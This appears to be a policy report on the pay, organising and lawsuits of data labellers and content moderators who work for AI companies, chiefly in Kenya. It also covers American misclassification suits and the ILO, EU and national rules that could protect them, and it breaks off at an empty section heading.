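Simple labelling is the work most exposed to automation, and many people in poorer countries are hired to do it. WageIndicator lists photo tagging, text review and video annotation among the tasks large technology companies outsource. If demand for these tasks falls, workers in Nairobi are likely to lose hours before American lawyers do. The Nairobi workers' hourly pay may not fall much, since it is already close to what other jobs offer, but few of them have savings or unemployment insurance to live on while they look for other work.

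Growth in expert work would help some data workers in India, Kenya and Egypt, many of whom have degrees. A single well-paid project could pay as much as several months of labelling. But a Kenyan accountant does not benefit from a vacancy that is open only to Americans or requires experience of American tax law. On Deel's platform, 58 per cent of AI trainers are in the United States, 7.2 per cent in India and 1.7 per cent in Kenya.

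Work that depends on local knowledge is more promising. A developer that wants its chatbot to give sound medical advice in rural Kenya needs people who know which clinics and medicines are available there, and it cannot move that work to a cheaper country. Such projects would benefit doctors and nurses more than the far larger number of people who now draw boxes around cars. The work may also be short-lived, because developers will stop paying for local knowledge once their models have acquired it.

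## What have data workers won by organising and going to court?

Organising has brought data workers a good deal of publicity, and moderators in Kenya have won the right to take Meta to trial. Very few workers have received more money, and some lost their jobs soon after complaining.

### Why data workers find it hard to organise

Most data workers are easy to replace, which weakens the threat of a strike. On a microtask platform, a worker who wants to organise a strike also has no list of colleagues and no shared workplace.

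American law also makes it harder for independent contractors to organise. The federal law that protects the right to form a union does not cover them, and they risk breaking competition law if they agree among themselves to charge more. Workers misclassified as contractors can therefore lose their bargaining rights as well as overtime pay.

Employees of outsourcing firms can at least talk to each other, which helps explain why so much of the organising has happened in Nairobi. But many are on short contracts, and AlgorithmWatch points out that workers "benched" between contracts must stay on call, so they cannot easily take another job. Others hardly know whom they work for. The Decoder describes how subcontractors for Chinese AI companies manage Kenyan labellers through WhatsApp groups and post daily performance rankings.

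Migrants have even more to lose. Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that now owns the moderation firm Majorel, hires foreigners in Kenya because it needs speakers of many languages in one place. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer who heads the Kenyan group the Oversight Lab, says the company tells immigration officials that its recruits have come for training. She says in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which carries a report by the French broadcaster RFI, that workers keep quiet because they fear the company will use their immigration status against them. Teleperformance did not respond to RFI.

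According to Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, former Sama workers have filed in court an exit form that forbids them to discuss the company or their work for five years. Workers who sign it cannot safely warn new recruits.

### Rating the clients on Mechanical Turk

Turkopticon, a website and browser extension, gave Mechanical Turk workers a way to help each other without a strike. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built it in the late 2000s, when they were graduate students. Workers used it to rate clients on how fairly they judged submitted work, how well and how promptly they paid, and whether they answered messages. Other workers could read the ratings before accepting a task.

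Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov tested the ratings in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020). A worker who did not know the ratings took tasks from many clients, and the researchers compared the pay. Working only for well-rated clients would have raised hourly earnings by about 40 per cent. The researchers also posted tasks from accounts with different reputations. Accounts with good ratings attracted work twice as fast as those with bad ratings, and the quality of the work was the same.

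That is strong evidence that information can weaken a buyer's power. Workers on the same site had hardly responded to small differences in the advertised price, perhaps because they could not tell from the price whether a client would pay. But the ratings only helped workers choose among the available clients and did not oblige any client to pay more. Turkopticon's organisers also campaigned against mass rejections of finished work, but stopping these required Amazon's cooperation. Amazon kept control of the site, and when it closed Mechanical Turk in 2026, years of ratings lost most of their use.

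### Unions and associations in Nairobi

More than 150 moderators voted to form the African Content Moderators Union in May 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They had worked for outsourcing firms on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, and wanted better pay and mental health care. In the documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Richard Mathenge, one of the organisers, traces the union's origins to conditions at Sama.

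The vote created an organisation but did not oblige any company to bargain with it. Under Kenyan law, an employer must recognise a registered union once it represents a simple majority of the staff eligible to join. That is difficult when contracts last a few months, and a union can lose its members at a workplace overnight if a client leaves. In June 2026 a Kenyan court confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The case was not specifically about data work, but the ruling should help data workers employed by outsourcing firms.

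The Data Labelers Association has a wider membership, including freelancers and transcribers. Joan Kinyua, its founding president, told the AI Now Institute that data workers had nobody to complain to if they worked for a month and were not paid. A visit by members of a German works council encouraged them to start their own organisation. The association wants higher pay, better mental health care and benefits, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Koebler reports that it signed up members at one of its largest events, held at the Nairobi Arboretum in February 2026.

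Kinyua says that "naming and shaming" works because technology companies dislike bad publicity, but she gives no example of a pay rise that followed. The association has joined drivers and delivery workers in an African Tech Workers Movement and belongs to an international alliance of gig workers. These connections could make it harder for a client to escape complaints in Nairobi by moving the work to Manila.

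Moderators' unions had the same aim when they launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi in April 2025. UNI Global Union, an international federation, coordinates the alliance, which includes unions from Africa, Europe, Asia and Latin America. The alliance wants living wages, limits on quotas and on exposure to disturbing material, and mental health care that continues after a moderator leaves. For this to work, clients would have to write these terms into their contracts with every outsourcing firm, because a firm that agreed to them alone could lose business to a cheaper rival.

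### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

In the United States, some of the people who rated and rewrote answers for Google's AI products joined the Alphabet Workers Union. Their complaints included unequal pay. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic paid raters it had hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors got $18 to $22. The difference is about $400 for a 40-hour week.

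GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 contractors the previous month. Two of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against employees who organise. One said they were dismissed for raising pay transparency, and the other said it was for speaking up for colleagues.

The dismissals may have had another cause. WIRED also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. If GlobalLogic expected to need fewer raters, it might have cut the same number of jobs even if no one had organised. To prove retaliation, the workers would need evidence about why GlobalLogic chose them, such as a manager's messages or a pattern of dismissing union members first.

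### Can Kenyan moderators sue Meta as their employer?

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. Sama dismissed him in 2019 after he organised more than 100 of his colleagues, according to MediaWell. In May 2022 he sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish, on behalf of himself and other moderators. He accused the companies of forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. Sama says it dismissed him lawfully.

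To hold Meta liable as an employer, the moderators have to persuade the court that it has jurisdiction over a company registered abroad, and that Meta employed them even though their contracts were with Sama. Meta disputes both points, arguing that it does not trade in Kenya, that Kenya's Constitution does not apply to it, and that Sama has accepted full responsibility as the employer.

Mutemi, who represents the moderators, replied that Meta earns money from Kenyan users and pays Kenya's digital service tax. She also cited a 2005 Kenyan appeal decision, which she read as meaning that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when the work harms the worker. These arguments appear in Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the text of a later appeal judgment.

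In February 2023 the labour court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes that Meta's extensive business in Kenya partly persuaded the judge. In the passage that the appeal judges quote, the judge gives a narrower reason. Motaung had not followed the rules for serving court papers on a foreign company, and the judge thought it fairer to let him correct this than to throw out the case. He got permission to serve Meta abroad in January 2024.

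#### The moderators' second case

In early 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation, and more than 200 people lost their jobs as a result. Sama gave economic reasons, but the moderators believed they were being punished for trying to unionise and for complaining about conditions, as DW's *Kenya* reports. In March, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, which had taken over the Facebook work. The group later grew to about 185. They said the redundancies were a sham and that Majorel had been told not to hire them. All three companies deny the claims.

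The moderators won their best-known ruling on 2 June 2023. Judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta "owned the job" and was their primary employer, and that Sama was only its agent and manager, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*. Nothias says the judge relied partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software to review posts. If other courts follow this reasoning, control through software could count as evidence of employment even when the client never meets the worker.

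Ongaya also extended the moderators' contracts and ordered medical and psychiatric care for them. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators, said in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that the decision was, as far as it knew, the first of its kind in the world.

The orders were hard to enforce. Sama told TechCabal that it had left the moderation business and had no work to give. In August the parties agreed to confidential mediation with Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, and gave themselves 21 days to settle. The talks failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

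#### What the appeal judges decided

In one of two judgments issued on 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's attempts to have the cases against it struck out. The judges said the labour court must hold a full hearing with evidence to decide whether Meta operates in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators, because these are questions of fact.

In the other judgment, the same judges lifted Ongaya's orders. They said he had extended the contracts before hearing the case in full, when it was still disputed whether an employment relationship existed (Muthoni, 2024, *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*). The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* similarly reports that Ongaya had issued final orders at a preliminary stage.

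The moderators have established that Meta must answer their claims in a Kenyan court, but not that Meta employed them. Many accounts mention only Meta's defeat, and some still cite the June 2023 finding that Meta was the "true employer" as if it settled the matter.

#### The position in late 2026

The labour court postponed its next rulings in February 2026, then moved the combined cases forward in April. It ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to be cross-examined on her sworn statement for the company, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her claims that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court also ordered Sama's witnesses to appear and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim.

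Her cross-examination could matter more than the earlier arguments about where Meta is registered. If Meta's software recorded how quickly each person worked, and Meta used the results to decide who stayed, Meta would be harder to describe as an ordinary customer of Sama. If Sama's managers set the targets and made those decisions, Meta's defence would be stronger.

It is uncertain how much the moderators want. Newsday carried an Associated Press report that they want $1.6 billion, which would be more than $8 million each. Nothias gives the same figure, 1.6 billion, for a compensation fund that claimants want in a different case, about Facebook's role in ethnic violence in Ethiopia. The reporter may have confused the two cases.

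### New claims against Meta and Sama

Thirty former Sama workers sued Meta and Sama in a separate case reported in August 2026. Muthoni writes that they had labelled images and recordings, including footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. One man said everything on his screen on his first day was sexual. He said this was not in his job description, and that when he protested he was given a confidentiality agreement to sign. He also said some of the material showed children.

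The workers want the court to cancel the agreements and award them 100 million shillings each, about $770,000. The reported total of 3.6 billion shillings would cover 36 people, not 30, so one of the figures is probably wrong. A ruling on the agreements could help many other workers, because it might let them describe their jobs without fear of being sued.

In November 2026, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa, 2026) reported that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability for what they called exploitative conditions. That month, the Oversight Lab demanded compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). Some of these workers may already be claimants in the older cases, so adding the numbers together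 could count them twice.

In the older cases, Meta has argued that it was not the employer. Meta, Sama and Majorel also say that professionals were available to look after moderators' mental health. That would not resolve every complaint, since a company can provide counsellors and still set a quota that leaves moderators no time to see them.

A French case may follow. In September 2026 the Oversight Lab, the Data Labelers Association and the French union CGT sent Teleperformance a formal notice accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of violating workers' rights, including through anti-union practices. If mediation does not begin within three months, they can sue in France. Because Teleperformance is based in France, they would not have to argue about whether a Kenyan court has power over a foreign company.

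### American suits over misclassification

An American worker who wins a misclassification case can claim the minimum wage, overtime and pay for unpaid training. In California, a worker is normally an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of the same kind. An intermediary that sells labelled data would struggle to argue that labelling is outside its usual business. It might reply, as ride-hailing companies have, that it only runs a marketplace.

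In 2012 data workers sued CrowdFlower, a labelling company that Appen later bought, for paying less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. CrowdFlower settled for about $585,000. A settlement gives workers money sooner than a trial might, but it leaves the legal question open, so the next group has to argue it again.

Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in California in December 2024, saying it had misclassified him and denied him overtime. Another former worker, Amber Rogowicz, sued the following month, saying her pay came to less than the minimum wage. Scale denied wrongdoing. The US Department of Labor also investigated the company's compliance with pay law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

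Surge AI faced a similar suit that month over DataAnnotation, the platform through which it hires many of its workers. The claim, which Surge rejected, covered unpaid training and tasks that took longer than the paid time limit. Workers have since brought misclassification claims against Mercor too.

In these cases, claims for unpaid time may be worth more than claims for a low hourly rate. California's minimum wage was $16.50 in 2025, when Mercor cut pay on one project to $16. Someone paid that rate for 40 hours a week would be owed $20 a week. Ten unrecorded hours would be worth at least $165, or about $248 at the overtime rate.

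Highly qualified trainers may have weaker claims. California exempts doctors, lawyers and some freelance writers from its strict test if they meet certain conditions, and applies to them an older test that gives more weight to who controls the work. Under that test, monitoring software and fixed time limits could be important evidence that the company controls the work.

### Did companies retaliate?

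In March 2026, after a news story about Sama's work for Meta, a Sama executive told staff not to speak to journalists and to report any enquiry to a manager. On 16 April, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies because Meta had ended its contract. The man who had complained about sexual footage says the company dismissed him to obstruct the workers' grievances. Sama said it had tried to keep the work and that changes to client programmes are normal in the industry, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

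The Oversight Lab says that job cuts by Meta and Sama have now affected nearly 2,000 Kenyan workers (HapaKenya, 2026). The moderators who lost their jobs in 2023 and the workers made redundant in April 2026 account for about 1,360 of them, so the total presumably includes other cuts.

None of this proves that Meta left to punish the workers. A client might also leave because of a leak, the cost, or a plan to automate the work. But if everyone on the project lost their job at once, retaliation against a few organisers would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary business decision. Outsourcing makes such a decision easy, because the client can end one contract without dismissing anyone itself.

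The moderators' claim that Majorel blacklisted them is also hard to prove. Individual rejections prove little, because a company can always say it preferred another applicant. Messages between Meta and Majorel, or a comparison of equally qualified applicants with and without experience at Sama, would be much better evidence.

Some former workers have used data protection law to look for such records. Kauna Malgwi, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, asked both companies for her data. Sama sent her some payslips and part of her confidentiality agreement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. She was surprised that Facebook also had data about her, which suggested that Sama had passed it on. Such sharing could help show how closely Meta was involved, though it does not make Meta the employer.

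### Pay, recognition, precedent and publicity

The clearest pay rise went to Appen's American raters, who got up to $4.50 an hour more on a Google project before Google ended Appen's contract. The largest payment came in 2020, when Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. About 11,250 people were eligible, so the average was roughly $4,600 before legal fees, with more for those who were seriously ill. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing. The moderators, like Appen's raters, had worked for outsourcing firms, so the settlement shows that a client can compensate outsourced workers without a ruling that it employed them.

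Recognition has mostly come from other unions, campaigners and journalists. The Nairobi organisations have had more success in gaining members and allies than in getting employers to bargain, which a union needs before it can secure wages or shorter shifts. Meeting Kinyua's demand to know the client and talk to it directly would change this more than another statement of support, because the client usually controls the budget.

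The most important legal gain is the Kenyan appeal judgment, which binds the labour court. A foreign technology company can no longer expect to escape a similar case in Kenya merely by stating that it is based abroad and did not sign the workers' contracts. But the moderators have spent more than four years getting this far, and most data workers could not afford such a case without help from a non-profit or a law firm willing to wait for payment.

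Publicity has produced smaller but quicker changes. Sama began counting meetings and corrections as working time after Fairwork raised the issue. But bad publicity can lead a client to leave, and the workers who spoke up may then lose their jobs before they benefit from any improvement.

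## What can labour law and supply-chain rules do?

Someone labelling data in Nairobi may work for a Kenyan firm or an American platform, on behalf of a developer that sells its models in Europe. Kenya can regulate the local employer, but the developer can move the work to another country. Europe can set conditions that any developer selling there must meet, wherever it buys its data. But most of the new rules depend on where the worker is, so they do little for people in Nairobi or Manila unless their own governments act.

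| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach Nairobi or Manila? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO convention on platform work (2026) | Governments that ratify it, which must then regulate platforms | Only if Kenya or the Philippines ratifies it | National courts and inspectors |
| EU Platform Work Directive (2024) | EU governments and, through their laws, platforms | No | National authorities and courts |
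| EU due diligence directive (2024, cut back in 2026) | The largest companies doing business in the EU | Yes, through the client, from 2029 | National supervisors, who can impose fines |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that put AI models on the EU market | It reaches the client but requires nothing on pay or conditions | European Commission and national authorities |

### The ILO's convention on platform work

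The International Labour Organization adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026. Delegates from governments, employers and unions approved it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, the National Law Review reports. India, where many data workers live, abstained (Jaiman and Garg, *ILO'S Convention For Platform Workers*, 2026).

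The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and no ratifications had been reported by early December 2026. A Philippine labour group called for ratification in June (Ecaldre 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*), and unions in Mauritius lobbied their labour minister in September (BWI, *Mauritius*). The treaty comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before December 2027.

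The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, online or in a particular place. The definition includes work by self-employed people, so a microtask platform would easily fit it. An outsourcing firm whose supervisors hand out the work in an office might not. The AI developer would usually be only the "requestor" of the work, and the convention gives requestors no duties.

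Platforms would have to pay workers on time and in full. But the minimum wage would apply only to employees, and governments would only have to "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed. Workers could ask for a written explanation of a decision that harmed their access to work, and for a review if an automated system withheld their pay or closed their account. Kenyans who lost money when Remotasks left could have used such a review, though it would not have kept the platform in the country.

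Under the convention, platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in explanations and reviews, which a government could interpret as very little. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026), he also says the right to leave a dangerous situation should protect online workers from harmful content. But that right requires an "imminent and serious danger", and if the harm builds up over months, a moderator may find it hard to say which video posed one.

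Enforcement would be difficult for platforms based abroad. The ILO can't force anyone to comply, though complaints from its members can lead to investigations, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Workers could go to court if their country had ratified the treaty and written it into national law. Under the treaty, the law of the place where the work is done should "preferably" apply, so a platform's contract could still choose another. De Stefano argues that such a clause cannot stand if it leaves workers without a practical remedy. A Kenyan worker owed $50 is not going to sue in California, and a Kenyan judgment is of little use against a platform with no office or money in Kenya.

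### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) gives platform workers stronger rights than the ILO treaty but applies only to work "performed in the Union", wherever the platform is based. An American company must therefore follow the rules for someone who labels images in Madrid. The directive does not cover someone who labels images in Manila, even if the company is Spanish or the worker uses an account registered in Germany.

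EU law presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the facts suggest that the platform directs and controls them, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Anyone who works through a platform, employed or not, has the right to know how its software makes decisions, including the grounds for refusing payment. Only a human may decide to close an account. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or use data to predict who will join a union. Workers can also take their ratings to another platform, which would help those who now have to start again as apparent beginners.

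Some of these rights would directly address problems that Mechanical Turk workers face. For example, a European worker whose client rejected a finished task through an automated system could demand written reasons. The directive also covers people hired through intermediaries, and countries can make the platform and the intermediary jointly liable. As with the ILO treaty, the AI developer is not automatically liable, because it may only be the platform's customer.

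The directive needs national laws to take full effect, and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. Cyprus and Malta already had laws giving some platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of the directive into effect. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*,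 2026).

The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late to implement directives. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch note that it fined Germany €34 million last year for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers. But even after a law is passed, it may not change much. Spain made food-delivery riders employees in 2021, and Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* describes a company that responded with cosmetic changes and faced no penalty in the law's first year. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the delivery company Glovo. A large bill may eventually deter other platforms, though it comes years after the riders needed the money.

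### Due diligence by the largest clients

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to covering data workers in Nairobi or Manila. It requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, and to prevent or end those they find. The 2024 version applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025 and cut it back in February 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the directive now generally applies to EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU.

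Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft easily pass that threshold. OpenAI probably will too, since with recent revenue of about $10 billion a quarter, it would need to earn only about 4.4 per cent of its revenue in the EU. Most intermediaries are too small for the directive to bind them directly, but it would affect them through their clients' contracts.

The duty extends along a company's "chain of activities", which includes suppliers that help to develop a product or service. Labelling data for a model should qualify. The directive's list of protected rights includes a living wage for employees and a living income for self-employed workers, so checking that a supplier meets a low legal minimum would not be enough. The developer also has to consider whether its own purchasing practices cause the problem, for example because it pays suppliers too little to cover decent wages.

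EU countries have until 26 July 2028 to put the changes into national law, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026), and companies have to comply from July 2029. National supervisors will be able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the cuts removed an EU-wide rule that would have let victims claim damages, so a moderator in Nairobi could claim damages only if the law of a particular European country allowed it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the cuts a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a "landmark shift".

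France already has a similar law. Since 2017, its largest companies have had to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Anyone with a legitimate interest can serve notice on a company that falls short and later take it to court. Unions and associations have begun this process against Teleperformance, but the law does not give them a similar claim against Meta.

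### Training-data rules that leave out labour

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers public and licensed datasets, scraped websites, data from users and synthetic data. It does not require companies to report how many people labelled or ranked the data, where they lived or what they earned. These rules were designed mainly for copyright holders.

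The Act does mention labelling in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must manage annotation properly and document their labelling procedures. A regulator could therefore find out how workers decided whether an object was a pedestrian, but not how long they had to decide or whether they earned the minimum wage. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act contains no labour requirement for it to enforce.

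*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* proposes filling this gap with mandatory disclosure and independent audits. A company that used data from Kenya would have to show evidence of living wages and safe conditions. Moderators would have limits on their exposure to traumatic material, and access to independent mental health care for at least two years after leaving. For medical AI and self-driving cars, regulators could require proof that labellers had suitable training and fair pay. This requirement might appeal even to officials who care only about accuracy.

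Disclosure would at least give researchers the contract and wage figures they now lack. Useful disclosure would include the number of paid hours in each country, the lowest hourly pay once unpaid time is counted, and the names of the intermediaries. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to require this, because its current text authorises only a summary of training content.

### Kenya, the Philippines and India

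Kenya's government has an interest in keeping foreign clients happy. It said in 2025 that outsourcing had created 19,650 jobs, nearly twice its target, according to allAfrica. While moderators were asking the courts to treat Meta as their employer, Kenya's Senate received the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. As introduced in 2024, the bill made the outsourcing firm, rather than its client, responsible for employees' claims.

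A law that shields clients from liability for another company's staff would weaken the moderators' main argument in any future case. It would also leave them with claims against the company that has the least money and least influence over quotas. Kenyan employment law would still protect them against Sama, but it would not help a freelancer on a foreign platform. Supporters of shielding clients can argue that they will avoid Kenya if they might be liable.

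In the Philippines, by contrast, the Labor Code makes a company that hires a contractor jointly liable if the contractor fails to pay its employees. In 2017, however, the labour department said in a circular that its detailed rules on contracting do not cover business process outsourcing, the industry that includes many data-labelling firms. Joint liability is also hard to enforce against a client with no presence in the country. Filipinos who worked for Remotasks as freelancers had to prove they were employees before they could claim an employee's wages.

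India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, lets the government charge platforms for workers' social security. The charge is 1 to 2 per cent of a platform's annual turnover, capped at 5 per cent of what the platform pays its workers. A platform that paid Indian workers $10 million a year would owe at most $500,000. The money can fund accident insurance, health care and pensions, but the law does not set a minimum rate per task.

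The Indian levy clearly covers ride-hailing, so it may also cover Uber's drivers when they label data between fares. It is less certain that the government could collect it from a foreign microtask platform, even though the list of covered businesses includes a broad category for any other platform that provides goods or services. But the approach suits data work in one respect, because workers do not have to prove they are employees to benefit.

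### Do private standards work?

Private standards can apply across borders more easily than labour law, because a buyer can put them in any contract. Fairwork, which gave Sama three points out of ten in 2025, rates employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with up to two points for each. For pay, an employer gets one point if workers earn at least the local minimum wage after their costs, and another if they earn a living wage. Fairwork cannot punish a low score, but AI developers could refuse to buy from firms that score below a set level.

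A living-wage clause in a contract goes further than a rating because the client can sue the supplier for breaking it, though the workers usually cannot. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, workers from factories in China, Bangladesh and other countries sued Walmart in the United States for failing to make their employers follow its code of conduct. An American appeal court rejected their claim in 2009, holding that the code allowed Walmart to inspect the factories but created no duty to the workers to do so. A data worker in Nairobi could have the same problem with a clause in an AI developer's contract unless the contract expressly allowed workers to enforce it.

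Audits alone have a poor record. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analysed inspections of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone achieved little. Conditions improved considerably when Nike also helped factories to schedule their work and become more efficient. In 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the factory had received an international certificate for good working conditions. The unpaid time that data workers spend on home computers is harder to inspect than a dangerous building.

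Companies can also drop their standards. Google used to require many of its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had removed these requirements and said it was not the employer of its suppliers' staff. The change came as American regulators were trying to make it easier to treat a client as a joint employer. A company that sets wages for a supplier's staff looks more like their employer, so liability rules can discourage companies from setting the standards workers want. A law requiring all large buyers to set such standards would avoid this problem, especially if it stated that setting them did not by itself make the buyer an employer.

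Public purchasing rules could help because governments buy AI services and can refuse to buy from companies that treat workers badly. EU law requires public authorities to make sure contractors obey labour law, including the ILO's core conventions, but those conventions do not set a living wage. A German regional law went further in a case about data work. It required companies bidding to digitise documents for the city of Dortmund to pay at least €8.62 an hour. One bidder, Bundesdruckerei, planned to have a subcontractor do the work in Poland. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German minimum could not apply to the workers in Poland, because it bore no relation to the cost of living there.

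The ruling concerned trade inside the EU, so it would not decide a case about Kenya. But its reasoning suggests that a purchasing rule would be better designed around the living wage in Nairobi, which would raise pay there without making Kenyan labour as expensive as German labour.

### Do higher standards drive work away?

Opponents of higher labour standards argue that the standards hurt the workers they are supposed to help, because clients can move the work to a cheaper country or automate it. Some evidence from data work supports this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2025 that moderation for Meta had moved to a site in Accra, Ghana, after the lawsuits in Kenya. The move shows how quickly a client can find workers elsewhere, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused it. Horton also found, in an experiment on an online labour market, that firms bought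 substantially fewer hours of work when they had to pay a minimum wage.

The clothing industry provides a longer record. In the 1990s Indonesia's government sharply raised the minimum wage, partly under American pressure, while activists campaigned against Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions in their suppliers' factories. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared the effects of the two in *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004). The higher minimum wage reduced employment among unskilled workers, but the campaigns did not. Targeted factories were more likely to close, but growth at the surviving factories made up for the lost jobs. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), again found large wage gains at the targeted factories and no significant loss of employment, though profits fell.

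Bangladesh has tested binding duties on buyers. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which unions could enforce through arbitration. The brands had to negotiate prices that let factories afford repairs, and promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years. Some factories that failed to make repairs lost their orders, but the country's clothing exports grew from about $21.5 billion in the year of the collapse to about $34 billion six years later. This growth makes it hard to argue that buyers left en masse, though it doesn't prove that the Accord caused no job losses, because exports might have grown even faster without it.

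Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) gives more rigorous evidence from the same industry. A group of brands enforced Bangladesh's law on safety committees at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories. Compliance improved and safety rose slightly, with no measurable loss of jobs. Safety committees are cheap, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a large pay rise would do.

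Other cases are less encouraging. *Responsible Sourcing?* (Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues, 2022) found that when multinationals in Costa Rica adopted standards for their suppliers, low-paid workers at those suppliers earned more, but the suppliers' sales and employment fell. A 2010 American law made listed companies report whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. Many buyers avoided the region because that was easier than investigating the mines, so honest miners and armed groups both lost customers. Disclosure rules for data work could have the same effect if they made Kenya look risky and gave developers no reason to stay.

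Data work is also easier to move than clothing production, because a brand that leaves Bangladesh has to find factories with the right machines and may lose favourable tariffs. The risk that simple labelling will move elsewhere is therefore probably higher than the clothing industry's experience suggests. That experience may be a better guide for work that needs a local language or a trained team, because those are harder to replace.

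#### Would higher pay speed up automation?

Grace Lordan and David Neumark found in *People versus Machines* (2018) that American minimum wage rises reduced low-skilled workers' share of jobs that machines could do. The same could happen to labelling, but for many tasks pay is already only a small factor in the choice between a person and a model. At $2 an hour, someone who compares 20 pairs of chatbot answers an hour costs 10 cents per pair, before the intermediary's margin. Doubling the pay would raise that to 20 cents. At either rate, the developer will use a model if it can do the job equally well for one cent, but will still need a person if the model makes mistakes that matter.

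Higher pay matters most for tasks where human labellers and models cost about the same. Some of those jobs would disappear sooner, so a law that raises pay would ideally also require notice and severance pay. But low wages cannot protect labellers' jobs for long if models keep getting cheaper.

### Duties on the buyer or on the local employer?

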